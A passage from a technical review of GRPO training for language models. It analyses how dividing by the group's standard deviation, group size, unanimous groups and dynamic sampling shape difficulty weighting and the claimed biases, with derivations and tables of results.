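Larger groups correct the direction of the update for a single question, because the standard deviation is then nearly the same in every group and acts as a constant factor. But they don't make the update the gradient of a function h(average reward). We can find h by integrating the weight when there are only two reward values, because the mean then determines the standard deviation and the weight is a function of p. With three values, policies with the same average reward can have different standard deviations, and in this example no function of the policy has the normalized update as its gradient everywhere (own calculation). For recipes that reward the fraction of tests passed or subtract a variable length penalty, the arcsine objective is therefore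 at best an approximation, which holds when nearly all of the variation in reward comes from correctness.

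## What changes at the group sizes used in practice?

The arcsine objective applies to groups so large that the share of correct answers is almost exactly p. Real groups usually contain between 4 and 64 answers, which limits how much extra weight a hard question can get. A lone correct answer in a group of eight has an advantage of √7, or 2.65, whether the model solves the question once in twenty attempts or once in a million. In an infinitely large group, a correct answer would have an advantage of 4.4 in the first case and 1,000 in the second (own calculation).

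### The update from one group

Suppose k of the G answers to a question are correct, where k is neither 0 nor G. Let S₊ be the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the correct answers in the group, and S₋ the average over the wrong ones. Bay and Yearick prove that, leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO's update for this group is exactly

update = √(k(G−k))/G · (S₊ − S₋).

The proof starts from the group's standard deviation, σ = √(k(G−k))/G. Each correct answer has advantage (G−k)/(Gσ), and each wrong one has −k/(Gσ). The update is the average over the G answers of the advantage times ∇ log π. The k correct answers contribute k(G−k)/(G²σ) times S₊, and the G−k wrong ones contribute the same coefficient times −S₋. Since k(G−k)/G² is σ², the coefficient is σ²/σ, or σ.

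So the division removes one of the two factors of σ. With mean-only normalization, both factors remain and the coefficient is σ². The table gives the two coefficients for groups of eight (own calculation).

| Correct answers out of 8 | Standard GRPO | Mean-only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Under standard GRPO, the coefficient for an evenly split group is 1.5 times that for a group with only one correct answer. Under mean-only normalization, it is 2.3 times as large. The same square root appeared a few months earlier in *V₀* (2026), which shows that the absolute values of a group's advantages sum to 2√(k(G−k)).

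Bay and Yearick call σ the size of the update. That is true in the one-logit model, where S₊ − S₋ always equals 1. In a language model, the length of S₊ − S₋ also varies from group to group, so two groups with the same k can produce updates of different sizes.

### A difficulty weight with a ceiling

Averaging over groups gives a weight that we can compare with the large-group one. Whatever k is, the difference S₊ − S₋ averages to Suk and Duan's gradient gap, which equals ∇p/(p(1−p)). The average update is a_G(p)·∇p, where

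a_G(p) = (average of √(k(G−k))) / (G·p(1−p)),

and k is the number of successes in G independent attempts with probability p. This is the exact difficulty weight for a group of size G. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, prove that it always lies between two bounds:

2(G−1)/G ≤ a_G(p) ≤ √(G−1).

To see why, write m = k(G−k). In a mixed group, m is between G−1 and G²/4, so √m is at least 2m/G and at most m/√(G−1). Both inequalities also hold in a unanimous group, where m is zero. The average of m is G(G−1)p(1−p), so averaging the inequalities over all groups gives the bounds.

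The weight approaches its upper bound as p approaches 0 or 1, because nearly every mixed group then has only one answer that differs from the rest. The table compares group sizes (own calculation).

| Group size | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 1.86 | 2.47 | 2.61 | 2.65 |
| 16 | 1.93 | 3.27 | 3.73 | 3.87 |
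| 64 | 1.98 | 4.34 | 6.74 | 7.94 |
| Large-group limit | 2 | 4.59 | 10.05 | unbounded |

With groups of eight, the hardest and easiest questions get at most about 1.4 times the weight of a medium one. This limit rises to about 2 times for groups of 16 and 4 times for groups of 64. The difficulty bias that Liu and colleagues named is therefore mild in small groups, and its strength depends largely on group size, which trainers usually choose for other reasons.

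The bias disappears in groups of two. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the advantages in a mixed pair from ±½ to ±1, which only doubles the learning rate. In groups of three, the weight is also constant, at √2 (own calculation).

*It Takes Two* (Wu et al., 2025) reports that GRPO with groups of two kept 98.1 percent of the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth as many answers and 21 percent of the training time. GRPO with groups of two doesn't weight questions by difficulty, so this weighting probably contributed little to the performance of the larger groups. It could still have helped if some other effect of small groups made up for its absence.

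At G = 8, a question with p = 0.05 gets 54 percent of its large-group update, while a question with p = 0.5 gets 93 percent. Bay and Yearick calculate that reaching 95 percent requires a group size of 11 at p = 0.5, 36 at p = 0.1 and 69 at p = 0.05. Their approximate formula for the fraction reached, 1 − 1/(8G·p(1−p)), works well for large groups, but at G = 8 and p = 0.05 it gives 67 percent instead of 54 because it ignores unanimous groups.

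They conclude that a uniform group size gives hard questions too few samples. That follows if the trainer's objective is the arcsine. If the goal is to maximize average success, equal weights are ideal, and the shortfall brings GRPO's weights closer to them. Mean-only normalization has no such trade-off, because a group of size G gives a fraction 1 − 1/G of the large-group update at every p.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) derives the same weight with a stabilizer ε added to each group's standard deviation. In a mixed group of eight, the standard deviation is at least 0.33, so an ε of 10⁻⁵ barely changes the weight (own calculation).

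The ceiling also changes the success recursion. For a trainer who averages over many groups of eight, the added term is a₈(p)/β, which is never above 2.65/β. The three runs followed earlier then end differently (own calculation):

- With p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1, the success probability settles at 0.62 instead of 0.68.
- With p_ref = 0.2 and β = 0.5, it settles at 0.98 instead of 1.
- With p_ref = 0.001 and β = 5, it settles at 0.0017 instead of alternating between 0.0023 and 0.059.

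The second fixed point near 1 also disappears in the first case. So much of the recursion's strangest behavior comes from the unlimited weight that an infinite group gives to rare answers. The mismatch with Mroueh's GSM8K run remains, because at β = 0.1 even the smaller term would add more than 18 to the log-odds.

### How often groups are unanimous

A group is unanimous with probability p^G + (1−p)^G, where the first term is the chance that every answer is correct and the second is the chance that every answer is wrong. The table gives this probability for three values of p, calculated for this report, along with Bay and Yearick's average over the Big-Math problems.

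| Group size | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | Big-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 66% | 96% | 59% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 43% | 92% | 44% |
| 16 | under 0.01% | 19% | 85% | 32% |
| 32 | under 0.01% | 3% | 72% | 23% |
| 64 | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 53% | 17% |

The Big-Math column shows the formula's results for Llama-3.1-8B's measured success rates. Bay and Yearick also drew groups of eight directly from the 64 recorded attempts at each problem, and 43 percent were unanimous, so the formula is accurate at that size. They describe 11.2 percent of the problems as unanimous at any group size because the model solved them in all 64 attempts or in none, but that claim is too strong. A problem with p = 0.01 has a 53 percent chance of yielding no correct answer in 64 attempts, so some of these problems would produce mixed groups if the trainer sampled more.

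Language-model training runs give similar figures. *EP-GRPO* (2026) logged 16,882 steps of a GRPO run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight. About 59 percent of the steps produced unanimous groups, and the share rose from 54 percent early in training to 62 percent late. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) trained two Qwen3 models on competition mathematics, also with groups of eight. Over the whole run, 54 percent of groups were unanimous for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 47 percent for the 4-billion one.

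Average accuracy is a poor guide to how many groups are unanimous, meaning all correct or all wrong. If every question had the same success probability, between 0.3 and 0.7, fewer than 6 percent of groups of eight would be unanimous. Zhang and colleagues measured at least 37 percent at every model size they tried. Differences between questions must account for the excess, since a dataset with average accuracy near one half can consist mostly of questions the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. Their smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, failed every attempt in 98 percent of groups and ended GRPO training with a success rate of zero.

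Unanimous groups don't further reduce a hard question's average update, because a_G(p) already includes them as zeros. As p falls, mixed groups become rarer, but each one produces a larger difference S₊ − S₋ on average. Zhang and colleagues point out that these two effects cancel, apart from the bounded variation in a_G.

The drawback is noise, because a hard question gets most of its training from a few large, irregular updates. If q is the chance of a mixed group, Zhang and colleagues show that estimating the average update with a relative error of e takes at least (1/q − 1)/e² groups. For an error of 10 percent with groups of eight, the minimum is about 200 groups at p = 0.05 and 1,200 at p = 0.01 (own calculation). A training run may sample each question only a handful of times, so luck largely determines which hard questions it reinforces.

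*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured both effects at G = 8. Its hardest class of questions contributed to 2.14 steps per run on average, compared with 5.26 for easy questions. When the hardest questions contributed, dividing by the standard deviation multiplied their centered rewards by 2.84 on average, compared with 2.43 for easy questions. The multiplier was therefore 17 percent larger for the hardest questions, but the easy ones produced a usable group about two and a half times as often.

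### Replacing unanimous groups

DAPO handles unanimous groups with dynamic sampling. The trainer samples groups for a batch of questions, discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong, and draws more questions until the batch is full of mixed groups. *DAPO* (2025) motivates this by noting that more questions yield only correct answers as the model improves. A batch of fixed size then contains fewer groups that affect the update, and the gradient becomes noisier.

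Replacing discarded groups with groups from other questions leaves the relative difficulty weights unchanged. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing, and the mixed groups keep their advantages, so each question still has weight a_G(p) for each time the trainer samples it. Only the overall scale increases, because the batch average no longer includes zeros. At Big-Math's rate of 44 percent, it would increase by a factor of about 1.8 (own calculation).

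Ellison and colleagues describe dynamic sampling as redrawing the same question until its group is mixed. Every question then contributes one mixed group, however rare such groups are, and its weight becomes a_G(p) divided by the chance of a mixed group, 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G. The table shows the weights with and without redrawing for groups of eight (own calculation).

| p | Weight, replacement from other questions | Weight, redrawing the same question | Groups needed per mixed group |
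|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.87 | 1.01 |
| 0.05 | 2.47 | 7.35 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.61 | 33.8 | 12.9 |

Redrawing removes the ceiling on the weight, which then grows as 1/p near p = 0, faster than in the arcsine objective, and as 1/(1−p) near p = 1. For groups of two or three, the weight is exactly proportional to 1/(p(1−p)), so training maximizes the log-odds. For groups of eight this is nearly true. The weight also grows without limit under mean-only normalization, because the constant weight is divided by the chance of a mixed group. Two systems that both use "dynamic sampling" by name can therefore have very different objectives, although a cap on the number of redraws would limit the difference (own calculation).

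In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that dynamic sampling makes a model avoid its wrong answers to hard questions instead of learning from its rare correct ones. They prove that keeping only mixed groups multiplies the average advantage of correct answers by 1/(1−p^(G−1)) and that of wrong answers by 1/(1−(1−p)^(G−1)). At G = 8 and p = 0.1, these factors are 1.00 and 1.92.

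The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion. A wrong answer to a hard question often belongs to an all-wrong group, where its advantage is zero. Discarding such groups removes zeros from the average, which accounts for the whole factor of 1.92. The advantages in the remaining groups don't change, and they still sum to zero within each group.

Gan and colleagues' remedy is to double the advantage of correct answers whenever fewer than half of a group's answers are correct. In their experiments on two Qwen3 base models, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was about 5 percentage points higher with this change than with the best of GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. Where it applies, the doubling multiplies the average update by 2−p, so it nearly doubles the weight of very hard questions (own calculation). The gain may come from this extra weight rather than from correcting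 an imbalance.

The evidence for dynamic sampling is mixed. In *DAPO*, adding it as the last of several changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50 percent. When Ellison and colleagues added it to ordinary GRPO and changed nothing else, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.7 to 38.5 percent for the smaller model and from 48.1 to 48.7 percent for the larger. The *DAPO* figure comes from a single exam and a larger model than either of these, and the benefit may depend on the changes *DAPO* made before adding dynamic sampling.

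The amount of sampling also varies. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating up to 3 to 9 times more samples per batch, partly because the trainer also discarded mixed groups that no longer fit in the batch. *DAPO* reports that total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer steps and because a few very long answers determine generation time.

Ellison and colleagues try to avoid the waste by running a short trial on 512 questions to predict which questions will move from all-wrong to mixed groups. Sampling those questions more often raised the smaller model's accuracy to 39.5 percent, or 40.1 percent when combined with dynamic sampling. The trial and the measurements around it required 14.7 percent as many answers as the main run.

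*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead gives hard questions more attempts. It attributes most unanimous groups to sampling too little. On one set of problems, the share of questions with only correct answers fell from 35.3 percent with four attempts to 10.2 percent with 256. One version of the method keeps sampling a question until it has enough correct answers, and the paper reports convergence up to twice as fast for the same total number of samples. It also warns that discarding hard questions may keep the model from learning them. Discarding an all-wrong group loses nothing compared with ordinary GRPO, though, because that group would have produced no update there either.

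A trainer can also learn from all-wrong groups, without the extra samples that redrawing needs, by giving each wrong answer a fixed negative advantage, as Chen and colleagues did in their study of overtraining. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that the average update from these groups points in the direction that increases pass@G. For one question, this is the same direction as increasing p, with a weight proportional to (1−p)^(G−1), which is largest for the hardest questions (own calculation).

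### A simulation with 6,000 questions

Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 one-logit questions used groups of eight, so it also tests the finite-group formulas. The share of unanimous groups matched the formula almost exactly and rose towards 1 as the questions became easy.

In the simulation, using a finite group also weakened the weighting. Dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of total update size on questions with p below 0.1 or above 0.9 from 14.3 to 17.0 percent. This increase is about a quarter of the large-group increase, which was from 13.9 to 24.7 percent.

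GRPO still did better on the hardest quarter of questions (0.99 against 0.88), but step size probably explains much of that gap. At G = 8 and equal learning rates, GRPO's average update is 2.1 times as large as the mean-only one at p = 0.5 and 3.0 times as large near 0 and 1. Raising the mean-only learning rate to match GRPO's average update at p = 0.5 would leave GRPO at most 1.4 times as fast on the hardest questions (own calculation). A version that redrew unanimous groups was the fastest, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples.

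These results do not involve a language model. The simulated questions share no parameters and have no text, so the program satisfies the formulas' assumptions by construction, and its agreement with them mainly confirms the arithmetic. Bay and Yearick suggest logging unanimous groups and update sizes by difficulty in a real training run. The runs by Ellison and colleagues provide the first measurement. The second would test the formulas more seriously, because in a network the length of S₊ − S₋ may also depend on difficulty, which could strengthen or cancel a weighting as mild as 1.4 to 1.

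## Is the group-relative advantage a biased estimate?

In a group of eight, the share of correct answers is only a rough estimate of p, the probability of answering the question correctly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that GRPO therefore undervalues answers to hard questions and overvalues answers to easy ones. Their theorem is correct, but "biased" can mean several things, and a method can be biased in one sense without being biased in the others. The advantage of a single answer may be wrong on average, the average update may differ from the gradient of p, or training may maximize a function of p other than p itself.

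### Advantages in mixed groups

Yang and colleagues define an answer's true advantage as r − p, where r is its mark, 1 or 0, and p is the model's probability of answering correctly. Mean-only normalization instead uses r − p̂, where p̂ is the share of correct answers in the group. The error, p − p̂, is the same for every answer in the group. The average of p̂ over all groups is p, so the average error is zero, as Yang and colleagues note in the revised version of their paper.

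The theorem leaves out unanimous groups, because they produce no update. All-wrong groups contribute nothing to the average of p̂, and all-correct groups contribute p^G. Removing both and dividing by the chance of a mixed group gives

average of p̂ in mixed groups = (p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1−p)^G).

Subtracting this from p gives the average error:

p(1−p) · [p^(G−1) − (1−p)^(G−1)] / (1 − p^G − (1−p)^G).

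The error is negative below p = ½, zero at ½ and positive above it. When a question is hard, a group has to be unusually successful to be mixed, so on average its mean is too high and its advantages are too low. With G = 8 and p = 0.05, the group mean averages 0.149 in mixed groups, and the average error is −0.099. At p = 0.3, the average error is −0.018 (own calculation).

If p is below 1/G, the advantage is too low in every mixed group, because one correct answer already puts p̂ at 1/G or more. For other questions, it is too low in only some mixed groups. Yang and colleagues calculate the chance that it is too low for group sizes from 2 to 8, averaged with equal weight on every value of p. The chance is above 78 percent for p below 0.25 and above 63 percent for p below 0.5. For some questions within these ranges, however, the advantage is more often too high. At p = 0.3 and G = 8, it is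 too low in 48 percent of mixed groups (own calculation).

The revised paper also gives the average advantage of each kind of answer in a mixed group:

- correct answers: (G−1)(1−p) / (G(1 − p^(G−1)))
- wrong answers: −(G−1)p / (G(1 − (1−p)^(G−1)))

The table applies these formulas to G = 8 and p = 0.05, and adds the average over all groups (own calculation).

| Advantage | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
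|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Average in mixed groups | 0.83 | −0.145 |
| Average over all groups | 0.83 | −0.044 |

The shortfall for correct answers comes almost entirely from a factor of 7/8, which doesn't depend on how hard the question is. A correct answer at p = 0.3 also loses an eighth. Wrong answers in mixed groups get nearly three times their true penalty, but about 70 percent of wrong answers to this question are in all-wrong groups, where they get no penalty. Averaged over both cases, a wrong answer gets −0.044, which is exactly 7/8 of its true advantage.

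### The average update

The factor of 7/8 holds for the whole update, and the proof is short. Let bᵢ be the average mark of the other G−1 answers in answer i's group. The group's marks add up to rᵢ + (G−1)bᵢ, so, as Bay and Yearick show,

rᵢ − p̂ = ((G−1)/G) · (rᵢ − bᵢ).

The advantage rᵢ − bᵢ is called the leave-one-out advantage. With the other answers fixed, bᵢ is a constant, so bᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ) averages to zero over the model's answers. That leaves the average of rᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ), which is ∇p. The average update with mean-only normalization is therefore exactly (G−1)/G · ∇p, for every p and every G of at least 2. This average includes unanimous groups, whose updates are zero.

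*Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) extends the result to agents whose attempts at a task share the same random events. These shared events make the attempts' rewards correlated, but the average update is still (G−1)/G times the true gradient.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this factor a bias. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does, and *Le Critique* (2026) calls the estimator "technically" biased. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats the factor as a rescaling of the learning rate. If all groups have the same size, the factor is the same for every question, so it can't shift training away from hard questions.

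Zhou and colleagues also show that the leave-one-out update is a U-statistic, a standard kind of estimator that averages some function over all pairs in a sample. For a pair of answers i and j, the function is

½ · (∇ log π(yᵢ) − ∇ log π(yⱼ)) · (rᵢ − rⱼ).

Two answers with the same mark contribute zero, and a correct and a wrong answer contribute half the difference between their gradients. A mixed pair occurs with probability 2p(1−p), so the average is p(1−p) times the gradient gap, which is ∇p (own calculation). Unanimous groups belong in the average because they contain only pairs with equal marks, and the average equals ∇p only when those pairs are counted.

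When unanimous groups are left out, the average update at G = 8 and p = 0.05 is 2.6 times ∇p, even though the advantages are too low on average. The remaining mixed groups contain about three times the usual share of correct answers, which makes the baseline too high. However, the extra correct answers increase the update by more than the high baseline reduces it (own calculation).

Suppose a trainer somehow knew p and used the true advantage r − p in every mixed group, still skipping unanimous ones. The average update would be

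(1 − p(1−p)^(G−1) − (1−p)p^(G−1)) · ∇p.

For groups of eight, the factor is always between 0.95 and 1, whereas with the group mean it is 0.875 for every question. Removing all error from the advantages would therefore change the relative weights of questions by at most about 5 percent. It would even slightly lower the weight of a question with p = 0.05 relative to one with p = 0.5 (own calculation).

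In tasks with several steps, advantages can be wrong even when the average update is right. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO compares every step with the expected reward at the start of the task. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of success at the start and a 90 percent chance once it is past the difficult part. The advantage of every later step is then 0.7 too high. But *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that, for large groups, this error doesn't change the average gradient, because it depends only on what happened before the step and so doesn't favor one action over another.

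What small groups do cost is noise. Gong and colleagues write the mean squared error of the leave-one-out update, for a batch of B questions with G answers each, as

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G−1)).

Here c₁ measures how much the gradient varies between questions, c₂ is the sampling noise that would remain if the trainer knew each p, and c₃ is the extra noise from estimating p with the other answers. The formula has no bias term. For a fixed total number of answers, larger groups reduce the last term but allow fewer questions, and the best group size is 1 + √(c₃/c₁). Groups of eight are best when c₃ is 49 times c₁ (own calculation). Gong and colleagues estimate the ratio during training and adjust the group size to match. They report better models than with fixed group sizes, with a modest increase in training time.

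The extra noise from not knowing p can be very small. In the one-logit model with G = 8 and p = 0.05, the c₃ term accounts for less than 2 percent of the variance of a question's update (own calculation).

### Where leaving out unanimous groups does matter

Resampling a question's group of answers until it contains both correct and incorrect ones makes the weights unequal across questions, even with mean-only normalization. For groups of eight, the weight is 2.60 at p = 0.05 and 0.88 at p = 0.5 (own calculation). This is a bias, but it favors hard questions, whereas Yang and colleagues describe a bias that neglects them.

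The factor (G−1)/G also becomes a real bias if the trainer gives questions different group sizes. It is 0.5 for a group of 2 and 0.97 for a group of 32 (own calculation), so questions with small groups get less weight. The leave-one-out advantage fixes this with almost no extra computation.

A trainer who estimates difficulty from mixed groups alone can also underestimate how hard a question is. A question that the model solves 5 percent of the time would appear to have a success rate of about 15 percent. A curriculum that drops questions once they look easy enough would then drop hard ones too early.

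Some methods deliberately change the average update. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds virtual samples to unanimous groups so that their answers share a nonzero advantage, and bounds how far the average update can move from GRPO's. This is a bias relative to GRPO, but it might be useful because the model otherwise learns nothing from all-wrong groups.

### Too little weight or too much?

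Yang and colleagues say that GRPO learns too little from hard questions, while Liu and colleagues say that its "difficulty bias" gives those questions too much weight. ElFadeel's online article lists both as flaws of GRPO. The two claims can both be true because they compare GRPO with different things.

Liu and colleagues take equal weighting of questions as the standard. By that measure, dividing by the standard deviation gives hard questions too much weight, though in groups of eight a question with p = 0.05 gets only about a third more weight than one with p = 0.5.

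Yang and colleagues compare GRPO's advantages with the values they would have if the trainer knew p. They prove that, with standardized advantages, correct answers in mixed groups get too small an advantage on average whenever p is below 0.5. For groups of eight, this remains true up to about p = 0.73 (own calculation). With the same group size and p = 0.05, a correct answer gets an average advantage of 2.35 instead of 4.36. A wrong answer averages −0.41 in mixed groups instead of −0.23, but only −0.12 over all groups. Averaged over all groups, both kinds of answer therefore get 54 percent of their large-group advantage, the same fraction as for the whole update (own calculation).

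Standard GRPO with small groups gives hard questions more weight than maximizing average success would, but less than maximizing the arcsine objective would. This shortfall counts as a bias only if the goal is to maximize the arcsine objective.

### Reweighting by training history

Yang and colleagues propose a correction called history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW). The trainer keeps a running estimate C of the model's accuracy over recent batches and updates it faster when accuracy is changing quickly. A question counts as hard if its group's success rate p̂ is below C, and as easy if it is above. With M = |p̂ − C|, the method multiplies the advantages as follows:

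- hard question: correct answers by λ·exp(M), wrong answers by λ·exp(−M)
- easy question: correct answers by λ·exp(−M), wrong answers by λ·exp(M)

The constant λ is the same for every answer, and 1.3 worked best.

They trained three models on the MATH dataset's 7,500 training questions, using groups of eight. The table gives average percent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks without and with the reweighting.

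| Model | GRPO | GSPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 → 48.7 | 47.1 → 49.2 | 46.8 → 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 → 52.5 | 50.2 → 51.7 | 50.7 → 53.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 → 27.1 | 24.9 → 25.8 | 26.5 → 28.1 |

The average rose in all nine comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. In five repeated runs of GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model, the reweighting added 1.4 to 3.2 points on each benchmark, far more than the variation between runs. With the same number of generated tokens, the average gain was 1.5 points. On MATH-500, the improvement came from the two hardest of the five difficulty levels. On tests of instruction following, science questions and tool use, the two Qwen models gained between 0 and 2.3 points. But the method is sensitive to verifier errors. When the researchers flipped the marks of some hard questions during training, the average gain fell from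 2.2 points to 0.6.

These results are good evidence that the reweighting helps on these models, but they don't show that it helps by removing a bias. All the runs kept unanimous groups, including the DAPO runs, which had dynamic sampling switched off. So the error in mixed groups was balanced by the zeros in the unanimous ones, as in the proof above.

HA-DW also raises the weight of both very hard and very easy questions relative to medium ones (own calculation), which is rather different from correcting the advantages. Suppose C = 0.5 and a question with p = 1/8 has one correct answer in its group. Leaving λ aside, the reweighting multiplies the correct answer's advantage by 1.45 and the wrong ones' by 0.69, which increases the average update by 36 percent. For a question with p = 7/8 and one wrong answer in the group, the update also increases by 36 percent, because most of it comes from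 the one wrong answer. Yang and colleagues found that both parts of the method helped. Reweighting only the hard questions gave 48.2 percent on the smaller Qwen model, compared with 48.7 for the full method.

Much of the gain also depends on λ, which can't correct an error that changes sign between hard and easy questions. With λ = 1, the average was 47.4 percent, only 0.9 points above GRPO, and with λ = 0.5 there was no gain. Running GRPO with all its advantages multiplied by 1.3 would show how much of the improvement comes from scale alone. The history matters less, since replacing C with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave 47.8 to 48.1 percent.

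Sampling more answers reduces the error more directly. Going from 8 to 16 answers per question cuts the average error at p = 0.05 from −0.099 to −0.039. Yet GRPO with groups of 16 averaged 47.0 percent, only half a point better than with groups of 8 (own calculations). If the error were what held GRPO back, the larger groups should have recovered much of HA-DW's gain. HA-DW's reweighting probably helps for the same reason that doubling the advantages of correct answers helped Gan and colleagues, which is that it shifts weight toward questions where the model still has something to learn.

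Yang and colleagues also tested for the bias directly. They picked 100 questions with exactly one correct answer in a group of eight and 100 with exactly one wrong answer, then sampled 128 new answers to each question. If small groups usually made hard questions look easier than they are, and easy ones harder, the kind of answer that appeared once in the group should have made up less than one eighth of the new samples for most questions. This happened for only 72 of the 200 questions. The other 128 questions looked at least as extreme in the group of eight as in the new samples (own calculation).

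This doesn't contradict the theorem, which fixes p and averages over possible groups. A trainer sees only one group and doesn't know p. If one answer in eight is correct, the group's success rate overestimates p for a question with p = 0.05 and underestimates it for one with p = 0.3. Which question is more likely depends on how many of each kind the dataset contains. HA-DW treats both questions the same way, because it measures a question's difficulty by the success rate of that one group.

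## Does removing the division by the standard deviation improve training?

In experiments that trained language models with and without the division, removing it helped a lot in one case, slowed training in another and made little difference in several. The largest difference came with a reward that depended on more than whether the answer was correct. With such a reward, the division does more than weight questions by difficulty.

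The case for removing the division began with Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues compared Dr. GRPO with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using MATH questions, right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. Under both methods, answers at first grew longer as rewards rose. Once the reward was improving more slowly, GRPO's answers kept getting longer but Dr. GRPO's did not. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks were also much shorter. The difference in length was similar on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Liu and colleagues claim that Dr. GRPO achieves similar reasoning performance with fewer tokens, not that it improves accuracy.

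Dr. GRPO removes both the division and length normalization, so this comparison can't show what either change does alone. The paper's best-known result, 43.3 percent on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model, doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division either, because the training also used a starting model specialized in mathematics, a particular prompt template and a selection of harder questions.

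Some of the open recipes compared earlier keep the division, and others omit it. The recipes also differ in several other ways, so the quality of the final models doesn't show which choice is better.

### Trials that change only the division

Three later papers compare training with and without the division, changing nothing else. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines a few given numbers to reach a target. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to find a path through a maze written as text, with a second attempt if the first fails. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reproduce the distribution of people's answers to opinion surveys.

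| Trial | Model and task | Group size | Measure | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 4 | average accuracy | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 4 | average accuracy | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Ildiz and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, mazes | 16 | success within two attempts | slower rise | faster rise |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, surveys | 2 | squared error (lower is better) | 0.491 | 0.508 |
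| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, surveys | 4 | squared error (lower is better) | 0.181 | 0.207 |

Removing the division had by far the largest effect on the smaller Countdown model. It solved 66 percent of puzzles in all 32 test attempts when trained without the division, compared with 36 percent when trained with it. Difficulty weighting can hardly explain this gap, because in groups of four the division gives the hardest and easiest questions at most 7 percent more weight than medium ones (own calculation).

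The reward is a more likely cause. An answer earned 0.1 for correct formatting, plus 0.9 for solving the puzzle. Suppose one group has one answer that solves the puzzle and three that are only well formatted, while another has one well-formatted answer and three that earn nothing. Without the division, the best answer's advantage is 0.675 in the first group and 0.075 in the second. With the division, it is 1.73 in both groups (own calculation), so a difference in formatting counts as much as solving the puzzle.

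Park and colleagues traced a stall in the training reward to the division by the standard deviation. Early in training the model solves almost no problems, so the rewards in a group are all 0 or 0.1. Dividing by such a small standard deviation makes the advantages at least 20 times as large (own calculation; the paper gives 20 as the maximum). The large negative advantages then lower the probability of every token in the penalized answers, including the token that ends an answer, so the model keeps writing after it has given its solution.

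To check this, one model was trained using only positive advantages and another using only negative ones, both after dividing by the standard deviation. Answer lengths in the first model followed those of training without the division, while those in the second followed training with it.

If the division can make answers longer by itself, removing it may account for some of the shorter answers that Liu and colleagues observed with Dr. GRPO. The effect was probably weaker in their experiments, however, because their rewards had no formatting component.

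The 3-billion-parameter model did better with the division, but by only 0.02. Small models often learn the formatting first and only later start solving puzzles, so how far a run gets in one epoch may depend on when that change happens. Other settings also affected accuracy: using groups of 16 throughout, without the division, lowered the smaller model's average from 0.85 to 0.78.

### Rewards that depend on the group

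In the survey trial, the model answered as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The reward for each answer depended on the real distribution of answers in that country and on how many other answers in the group matched it. Gao and colleagues measured the squared difference between the model's distribution and the real one on 510 unseen questions. The difference was slightly larger with the division, by 0.017 in groups of two and 0.026 in groups of four. Results from different seeds varied by up to 0.042, so these gaps may be due to chance.

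Dividing by the standard deviation had a clearer effect in the second test. The model chose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and earned a bonus for choices that differed from the others in their group. With groups of four, the calculated fixed point gave the best option a probability of 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. The trained models ended at 0.878 and 0.695. The calculated values were 0.792 and 0.713 with groups of eight, but almost equal with groups of six.

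The division here changes how much the answers to one question count relative to each other, as in the earlier example with three reward values. These results are good evidence that the division can move a fixed point, but they don't show what difficulty weighting does.

### The maze trial

Of the three trials, the mazes come closest to the theory, because each path is simply right or wrong. The model learns whether its first path failed before it tries again. Ildiz and colleagues tested three ways of assigning rewards:

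- one mark for the whole sequence, which is 1 if either attempt succeeds
- a separate mark for each attempt, compared only with other answers that reached the same attempt
- separate marks, with less weight on the first attempt when the second usually succeeds

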